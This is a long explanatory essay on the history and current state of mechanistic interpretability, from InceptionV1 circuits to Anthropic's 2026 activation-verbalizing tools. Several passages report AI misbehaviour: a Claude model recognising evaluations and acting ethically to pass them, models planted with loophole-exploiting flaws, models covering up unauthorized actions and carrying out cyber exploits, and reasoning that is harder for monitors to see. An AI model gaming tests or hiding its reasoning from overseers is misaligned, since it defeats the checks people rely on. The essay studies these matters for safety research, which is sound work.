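Nobody outside the company can reject a paper on this site, but outsiders do comment. The 2022 paper on induction heads was published with replications by outside researchers, including the test by Scherlis's group at Redwood Research. The most elaborate case so far is a July 2026 paper, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarizes for general readers. The paper reports that Claude has a small set of internal representations, called the J-space, that it can put into words and reason with, while most of its processing happens outside that set. The paper compares this to a theory of human consciousness, and Anthropic invited comments from the neuroscientists who developed the theory, as well as from philosophers and Nanda.

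*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) shows how outside review changed an Anthropic paper. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey while the paper was still being revised. They objected that in people a perception enters consciousness abruptly or not at all, and that the draft had not shown this for Claude. Anthropic then added an experiment with ambiguous evidence, in which early layers represented the ambiguity and the J-space in later layers settled on one reading. Dehaene and Naccache also thought the draft's estimate of 25 simultaneous concepts was high compared with human working memory. A further analysis found that the 25 concepts amount to about six separate ideas. The commentary marks the passages written after such changes, so readers can see the effect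 of the review, which few journals allow.

But Anthropic chose the reviewers, and two of them had developed the theory the paper relies on. A harsher critique had to appear elsewhere. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* argues that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness, and that none of the paper's control experiments address this. It also complains that such enormous papers, released in quick succession, are hard for anyone to answer in time. Olah and Carter wanted long explanations because they save readers effort, but a very long paper can also be hard to check.

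### Neural networks as objects of natural science

The habits concern evidence as well as presentation. *Zoom In* describes interpretability as what Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, called a pre-paradigmatic field, one that has not yet agreed on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge the results. Researchers from deep learning tended to want a benchmark, a standard test that scores every method, while those who study how people use computers preferred experiments with human participants.

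Olah and his co-authors objected that two existing ways of evaluating interpretability methods mostly measure whether a method is useful, while they wanted to know whether statements about a network are true. They proposed to study a network as biologists study an organism. Interesting claims about a whole network are hard to make reliably true, so they made small claims about circuits, which are groups of a few neurons and the weights between them. An experiment can show such a claim to be false, and if the circuit is small enough, whether the claim is true becomes a mathematical question. They hoped that people could eventually break down claims about a model's behaviour into many of these small claims.

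Several of the group's seven arguments about curve detectors came from research on animal vision, where scientists also look at which images excite a cell, then test it with artificial ones. In 2019 the neuroscientist Brian Wandell urged the group to stop using tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus changes, and to pay attention to whole families of neurons.

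The group also used history to defend research that relies on visual observation. Microscopes existed for about fifty years before Robert Hooke's drawings made them important to science, and his discovery of cells involved no statistics. Four years later, Olah and Jermyn developed this into a general argument in Anthropic's *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, dated 8 March 2024.

Olah and Jermyn argue that a single number hides most of what is happening, which is acceptable in a mature field where everyone knows what the number means. Interpretability researchers often invent a measure and compute it very precisely without checking that it tracks the property they claim it does. Good numbers had misled their own team in this way when it tried a new penalty for sparse autoencoders. Measurements are also best at deciding between known hypotheses. A nineteenth-century physicist comparing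 theories of why the sun shines would not have considered nuclear fusion, because it had not been discovered.

To judge whether a qualitative result is real, Olah and Jermyn look for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too complex to be noise that could only have come from the thing under study. They count DeepDream pictures and the curved grids of weights in InceptionV1 as examples. Saliency maps fail this test because their striking outlines may come from the photograph. A pattern that passes counts as evidence even if the researcher picked it out of hundreds of dull ones, just as the cells Hooke saw would have been real however many other things he had looked at.

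Inspecting the weights can show whether a structure exists, but it is much less reliable for showing what the structure means or how common it is. *Zoom In* said that neuron 4e:55 was not responding to something that cats and cars have in common. Cammarata, who wrote the paper with Olah and others, now thinks it was. He found that the neuron responds to a V shape that occurs in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He also writes that the circuit in which a car detector fed into dog neurons was the only one of its kind he ever saw, and that later neurons don't use it as the group had supposed. Anyone could look at the weights, but the six co-authors may have agreed on the wrong interpretation, and much of the field followed them.

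The claim about 4e:55 was specific enough to test, as the natural-science approach requires, though it took six years for someone to do so. The new account is disputed. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton, who had studied the CoinRun network, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models. Cammarata still prefers examples to scores. He estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses in one open language model have one main function, but he included a figure mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

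The people who wanted benchmarks and user studies also have a good case. Olah's group had looked at thousands of optimized pictures without discovering that ordinary photographs help people more. A small experiment by Borowski's group showed that they do. Nor would browsing a gallery of dictionary features have revealed that a simple probe detects harmful prompts better than those features do. In December 2025 Nanda, Smith and their colleagues at Google DeepMind made measuring progress empirically part of their new approach. Looking closely at examples seems to be the better way to find hypotheses, and some of the measurements that corrected them took little effort.

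### Who can repeat the work?

Anyone can download InceptionV1, so a student with a laptop could use the free Lucid library and the notebooks to make a picture of the same neuron that Olah's group was writing about. Olah and his co-authors thank three participants in the Slack channel for detailed feedback, and one of them, Stefan Sietzen, pursued many of the ideas himself.

Openness is also why so much is known about the weaknesses of the early work. Borowski, Geirhos, Gorton and their colleagues could test the group's claims on the same network, and Cammarata could retrain it years after leaving OpenAI. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this for the Dallas circuit or the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Outsiders can apply the same method to another model, but if they get a different result, they can't tell whether Anthropic made a mistake or the models differ.

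Other researchers can check the methods, and often do so quickly. Anthropic published a preliminary note on crosscoders, dictionaries that cover several layers or several models at once, on 25 October 2024. GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, lists an open-source replication from two days later. Nanda's commentary on the J-space paper includes a replication of some of the paper's findings on a model with public weights.

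Anthropic has also released more over time. In 2021 it released PySvelte, a small library for interactive diagrams, but only described Garcon, its tool for studying large models. Since 2025 it has supported free circuit-tracing software, and its fellows often work on open models. The Jacobian lens, the method behind the J-space, is one example. It estimates what an internal activation disposes a model to say by averaging the activation's effect on the output over many contexts. After the paper came out in July 2026, someone posted an improvement on LessWrong. Anthropic included the improvement in a new version in October and released the code, the fitted lenses and a demonstration on Neuronpedia, using an open model from the Qwen family.

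This restores much of what outsiders had in 2020, but they still can't repeat the experiments on Claude, which matters most. People use Claude, and Anthropic's safety claims are about Claude, so a replication on Qwen is only indirect evidence for those claims. Outsiders' own discoveries have the same limitation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, praises Goodfire's recent results on neurons in open models but regrets that nobody can tell whether they hold for models whose designs companies keep secret. Anthropic has understandable commercial and security reasons not to publish its weights, but it could still give a few independent researchers enough access to repeat the main experiments on Claude. That would be worth more than another round of invited comments.

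### Two communities studying language models

*Distill*'s editors had said that journals can make distant groups respond to each other. Specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text, think this failed to happen when mechanistic interpretability moved to language models.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, explain that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency maps. Shortly before Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague who had been put off by saliency maps told him that all interpretability was "bullshit", and Olah wanted such people to reconsider. The distinction made sense in computer vision, where Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new. But language researchers had been examining the insides of their models since about 2016 by training probes, studying attention heads and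 linking single neurons to sentiment and grammar. They had also run a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018.

The newcomers mostly came from outside the field, and many of them worried that AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many language researchers didn't know this community existed. When its papers reached academic conferences, these researchers complained on social media that the community kept rediscovering their results. Jacob Andreas, for example, joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

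Nanda's popular guide credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, which tests causes by copying activations from one run of a model into another. Two groups had already used it on neural networks in 2020. Language researchers had also found by 2019 that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so they knew that a probe's abilities could be mistaken for the model's. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that "mechanistic" now often describes who wrote a paper more than what is in it. Even the contrast with saliency maps has faded, since the mechanistic community has taken up gradient-based attribution again.

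*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the other side's reply that detailed accounts of mechanisms provide deeper insight than the older methods. This is fair for induction heads. Earlier studies had described what single attention heads do, and Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that Anthropic's group went further by explaining how pairs of heads work together. They also credit the newcomers with much of the field's current popularity. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint about ignoring earlier work, and Nanda has conceded that mechanistic researchers still neglect the interpretability sessions at language conferences.

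Olah and Carter had predicted that a field fragments when its members can't keep up with each other. They proposed better explanations as the remedy, but Anthropic's unusually well-explained papers may have worsened the split in one respect, because newcomers can learn the subject from them without reading anything older. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular tutorials often start their history of language models in 2021 or 2022. The split probably also delayed useful comparisons between methods. Probes were a standard tool in language research years before Anthropic trained its first large dictionary, but the company didn't publish its note comparing dictionary features with classifiers trained on raw activations until October 2024, a year after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

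## How did the scale of the work and its stated aims change?

InceptionV1, which Olah studied at Google and for most of his time at OpenAI, has just under 7 million parameters. Anthropic's 2022 study of induction heads included a model with 13 billion, roughly 1,900 times as many. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its Claude models, so they can't be included in this comparison.

| Stage | Models | Parameters | Units examined | People | Labour or computing |
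|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2015–2018 | InceptionV1 | Just under 7 million | Every channel, by optimized picture | 3 to 7 authors per article | 2,560 optimization steps per picture |
| OpenAI, 2018–2020 | InceptionV1, then CLIP | Just under 7 million for InceptionV1 | About 10,000 neurons, about 3,000 of them understood | Team of 5 in June 2020 | Months on ten curve detectors |
| Anthropic, 2021–2023 | Its own research models | Up to at least 13 billion | Attention heads, then 4,096 features in a one-layer model | Team size unknown | 8 billion activation vectors to train the one-layer dictionaries |
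| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | Up to 34 million features, then graphs of single prompts | 27 authors on the Haiku study | One or two hours to understand a graph; computing unknown |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and others | Not public | Written descriptions of whole activation vectors | 20 authors on the main paper about the method | Two extra language models for each model studied; computing unknown |

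Months of work on curve detectors produced an account that applies to any image, while an attribution graph takes hours and explains one prompt, so the drop in time does not mean the work got faster. Computing needs have grown. A student could make the 2017 pictures on a laptop, but training a transcoder for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take a single high-end chip more than five months. The research team grew less than the author counts suggest, because Anthropic's papers also list people who trained and ran the models.

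The 3,000 neurons that the OpenAI team thought they understood are not directly comparable to the 34 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The 3,000 were out of 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1, a total set by the model's designers. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, and a bigger one divides the same activations more finely, as when one feature for San Francisco became eleven. People had also studied the 3,000 neurons, whereas nobody has looked at most of the 34 million features.

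Amodei writes in his April 2025 essay that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Those figures would put the share found at about 3%, or closer to 1% if only the roughly 12 million working features are counted. Neither percentage means much if the number of concepts depends on how finely one divides them.

### What the work was for

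In 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka presented their pictures as a way to check what a classifier had learned. They hoped to catch mistakes such as treating an arm as part of a dumbbell.

By 2018 Olah and his co-authors had the more ambitious aim of letting people correct a model's reasons during training, as well as its answers. That aim concerns human oversight, so safety was one of the group's motives well before Anthropic existed.

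In the Circuits thread at OpenAI, Olah and his collaborators took on a harder goal with a narrower scope. They put heavy effort into reverse engineering a single network, InceptionV1, to see how much they could learn. If the claims in *Zoom In* were right, people could in principle understand the whole network, one small circuit at a time.

From 2021, Olah's team at Anthropic studied language models, and its stated purpose was safety. On the front page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic says the team wants to understand these models "to better plan for a future of safe AI". In May 2023 the team described its current research as laying a foundation and published a note, *Interpretability Dreams*, about what it wanted to build on it.

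Some safety questions require a more complete understanding of a model than others. An investigator can find out why a model took a particular harmful action by understanding only the parts that contributed, but showing that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive requires an explanation that leaves almost nothing out. Much of the disagreement since 2025 has been about whether an explanation that complete is possible, and whether to keep working on it if it isn't possible soon.

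### An MRI for AI

Amodei's essay is the most confident statement of the ambitious aim. He wants a "brain scan" for AI models that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and ways for users to get around a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problem they found, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI to follow a disease. He expects such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic approves its most capable models.

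In the essay, Amodei writes that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a true "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. He also writes that Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The 2027 goal reflects his worry that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He considers it basically unacceptable to deploy such systems in total ignorance of how they work.

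He was optimistic because the tools had improved so quickly. A year earlier, he notes, nobody could trace the thoughts of a neural network or identify millions of concepts inside one. He also describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools.

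It will be hard to tell whether the goal for 2027 has been met. To know whether a tool detects most of a model's problems, researchers need to know how many problems the model has, and they know this only when they planted the problems themselves. A tool might find nine out of ten planted problems and still miss the ones that arise naturally in training.

Amodei also asked governments to help. He proposed that companies disclose how they test their models, including how they use interpretability, and that the United States restrict chip exports to China. He argued that a lead of one or two years could allow some time to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He thought it was too early to require interpretability tests by law, since nobody could yet specify what such a law should require.

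### The argument from complexity

A month later, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argued in the online magazine AI Frontiers that Anthropic was investing in the wrong approach. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had criticized the approach for years.

Their main argument is that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't track every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. People can't fully explain their own choices either, such as why they took one parking space rather than the one next to it.

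They also argue that an advanced model is too large for a short explanation to capture. Its weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a compression of about a billion to one. If so short a description captured the model, they argue, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller in the first place. A summary must therefore leave things out, and these will be the unusual cases, where safety problems often occur.

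The article's strongest point is about unusual cases. It fits Anthropic's finding that its own graphs often have error terms exactly where a disguised request needs explaining. The argument from size is weaker. It shows that a complete account of a large model will be enormous, but nobody has to hold the whole account in mind at once, just as no programmer holds a whole operating system in mind, and computers can search an explanation that is too long for a person to read.

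Hendrycks and Hiscott also judge the field's returns to be "roughly nonexistent". They cite a neuron in BERT, a language model from Google, that seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different dataset. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

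This verdict is too harsh. The review leaves out induction heads, whose basic mechanism outside researchers had confirmed. It also leaves out the circuit-tracing papers that Anthropic had published seven weeks earlier. And it counts the failures of saliency maps against mechanistic interpretability, a term Olah coined partly to distance his work from saliency maps.

They recommend working from the top down instead, and point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that single components matter less than how the whole is organized. In representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop, researchers look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to something like honesty, then strengthen or suppress it. This approach has produced practical ways of changing models, but someone has to decide which concept to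 look for, so it is no better at finding unusual cases that nobody thought of.

### Google DeepMind gives up on completeness

Google DeepMind's change of strategy in December 2025 was more significant because it came from people who had spent years on reverse engineering. Nanda, Smith and their colleagues wrote that they had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

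They give several technical reasons. Dictionaries leave an approximation error that shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one component, others often compensate, so the experiment misrepresents what the disabled component did. Most methods explain single predictions, but modern models write long chains of reasoning and use tools, and each word they produce becomes input for the next step, which makes their behaviour much more complicated. Models designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete.

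Their preferred example of useful work came from Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate dropped unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's group built a direction v for awareness of being tested from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and subtracted it from the model's activations:

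v = h(one prompt) − h(the contrasting prompt)

h ← h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. With the direction subtracted, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Nobody needed a complete account of how it recognized tests, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple subtraction.

The 8% is less certain than the simplicity of the method suggests, since pushing activations in any direction can have side effects. Nanda, Smith and their colleagues acknowledge that these are difficult to tell apart from reduced awareness of the test. But the subtraction showed that the 0% rate depended on the model recognizing the test, which makes that rate misleading.

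The team now starts from a specific goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and picks a task on a current model that measures progress towards it. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but they aim to do so for at most two weeks before looking for a task to validate what they found. The team regrets spending much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without knowing what a lower error would let anyone do.

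In a companion post, the Google DeepMind team explains how interpretability can help without near-complete understanding. For example, if a model inserts a security flaw into important code, investigators need to know whether it was scheming or confused. The team calls this kind of investigation "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". It requires evidence about one hypothesis and one incident, whereas proving a model safe would require evidence about everything the model might do. Low-compute detectors that read activations could also help flag dangerous behaviour as it happens.

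Nanda and his colleagues call reverse engineering one bet among several and can't rule out that it would succeed with more time. They moved away from it partly because they give substantial weight to human-level AI arriving within two to five years and want research that is useful by then. Someone who expects it in thirty years has less reason to hurry, though Nanda and his colleagues think frequent feedback would be valuable even on that timeline.

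### Who still defends the long-term programme?

In the discussion of the post by Smith and his colleagues, one researcher objected that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories, and would have achieved less if they had considered only work that would be useful within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both claims could be true, since rare discoveries can matter more than all the ordinary ones put together, but this doesn't show that interpretability is about to produce one.

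A forum post called *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the more specific objection that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler ones on a practical task, the research that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it explained anything. This is a real risk, and Nanda and his colleagues accept part of the objection when they warn that optimizing too hard for a substitute task can defeat its purpose. They answer that a task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers can predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving, then try it.

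Cammarata makes the most optimistic case for full understanding. If neurons can be read without a second network to separate them, much of the approximation error that discouraged Google DeepMind is avoidable. In 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that used language models to describe neurons, and it found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. In his preliminary 2026 audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, only about 2 to 4% of neuron responses were not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, and proposes using AI agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale impossible in 2020.

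The contrast between these figures overstates the change because the two projects judged neurons differently. Cammarata also warns that the exact percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, one researcher described the essay as the most important AI paper of the year. Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, explaining them is only the first of the two steps that Olah set out in 2020, and the second, explaining the weights between them, remains unfinished.

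Some people at Anthropic are working on the weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still describe the hope of reading a network as people read a computer program. They studied interference weights, the accidental connections between unrelated features that had complicated circuit tracing in 2025. They trained a one-layer transformer, broke it down into direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, and scored each connection by how much it changes the model's output and whether that change helps or harms the model.

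If researchers could reliably identify the irrelevant and harmful connections, they might remove them and leave a much sparser network containing only the circuits the model needs. The work attempts to give an account that holds for every input, which attribution graphs do not provide. But the model studied has a single layer, like the ones Anthropic began with in 2021, while the company's commercial models have become much larger.

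### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, a year after Google DeepMind's announcement, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's team had made a similar shift towards research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The team no longer treats complete explanation as its central goal, but it still does basic science, studying how models think and how training on some situations affects their behaviour in others. It also wants to describe models at several levels of abstraction, not only by their smallest components, which brings it somewhat closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended.

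One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check that text for signs of bad intentions. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do more of its reasoning internally can also hide more of it, so tools that inspect activations become more valuable.

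The other main reason is that there are now real incidents to investigate. Claude and other models have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up unauthorized actions. The team has worked on several of these incidents. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and which part of its situation prompted the action, and they need an explanation the public can follow.

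These are good reasons to move people to urgent work, but they don't show that complete understanding is impossible or unnecessary. If anything, thorough knowledge of a model's internals matters more when the model reasons silently. But a method that might work in ten years can't help with a model that companies are using now. Lindsey also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable.

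Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools on its models in use. Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This suggests that the team does not yet have the dependable scan Amodei described, although it already uses parts of one. His target year is a few weeks away.

### Asking a model about its activations

A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of features that someone has to label. Text-based methods instead train a language model to interpret activations. *LatentQA* introduced a version in which a model receives another model's activations and answers open-ended questions about them. In December 2025 Anthropic posted work on what its researchers call activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations.

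Training the oracle requires questions with known answers. Suppose researchers instruct a model to speak like a pirate and record its activations as it reads the next message. They can then show the oracle only those activations, ask what role the model has adopted, and reward the answer "a pirate". They hope that after many such examples the oracle will also correctly answer questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested.

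The questions that matter most for safety have no known answers to train on. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) propose a way to train without them. As Anthropic explains in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, nobody can check directly whether a description of an activation is right, but researchers can check whether it contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

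The method uses two models, both made from copies of the one under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h in place of one token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs of text, z.
2. The reconstructor reads only z and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, but no gradient passes through the verbalizer's choice of words, so the researchers train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. They sample several descriptions of the same activation and reward those that lead to a better reconstruction.

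This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle end up using a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on ordinary summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalized the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point.

They measured quality by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The score rose from around 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries to 0.6 to 0.8 by the end, so the text still leaves out a substantial part of each activation.

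### How far can anyone trust the descriptions?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on the couplet about the starving rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations at the line break.

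The change worked in roughly half of the attempts, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common as the new ending. Some of the lines were strange, including one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". The result shows that the descriptions can capture something the model uses, though the 2025 experiments with features had already shown that the model's choice of rhyme can be changed in advance.

A more useful result came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was persistently treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They could confirm the explanation in the data, so the evidence for it is much stronger than a plausible description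 alone.

The descriptions also include made-up details. For a text about a dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king the text never mentions. The details are often wrong while the general theme is right, perhaps because a wrong king from the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor get close to the original vector. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes rather than rely on single statements.

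Made-up details about a text are easy to catch by reading the text, but a claim that the model suspects it is being tested cannot be checked that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore examined whether these claims appear where one would expect them. The descriptions mentioned suspicion more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

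This is reasonable evidence that the method picks up something related to suspicion, but there is another possible explanation. Because the verbalizer is itself a capable language model, it might infer from the activation that the text looks like a test and write that the model suspects one, even if the model had not drawn that conclusion. A simple probe is less able to add its own conclusions.

Anthropic also has a more restricted tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out single words instead of writing paragraphs. The October 2026 version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, estimates their effect on the output separately for each cluster, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. The lens is still a single linear map at each layer, so it can't reason about an activation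 as the verbalizer can, but it also can't express a whole thought.

In their most practical test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read the descriptions found the root cause more often than those using other methods. They could also succeed without seeing the data that had caused the problem, whereas agents in earlier work had needed that data. As in the exercise Amodei described, however, people had planted the flaw and knew the right answer.
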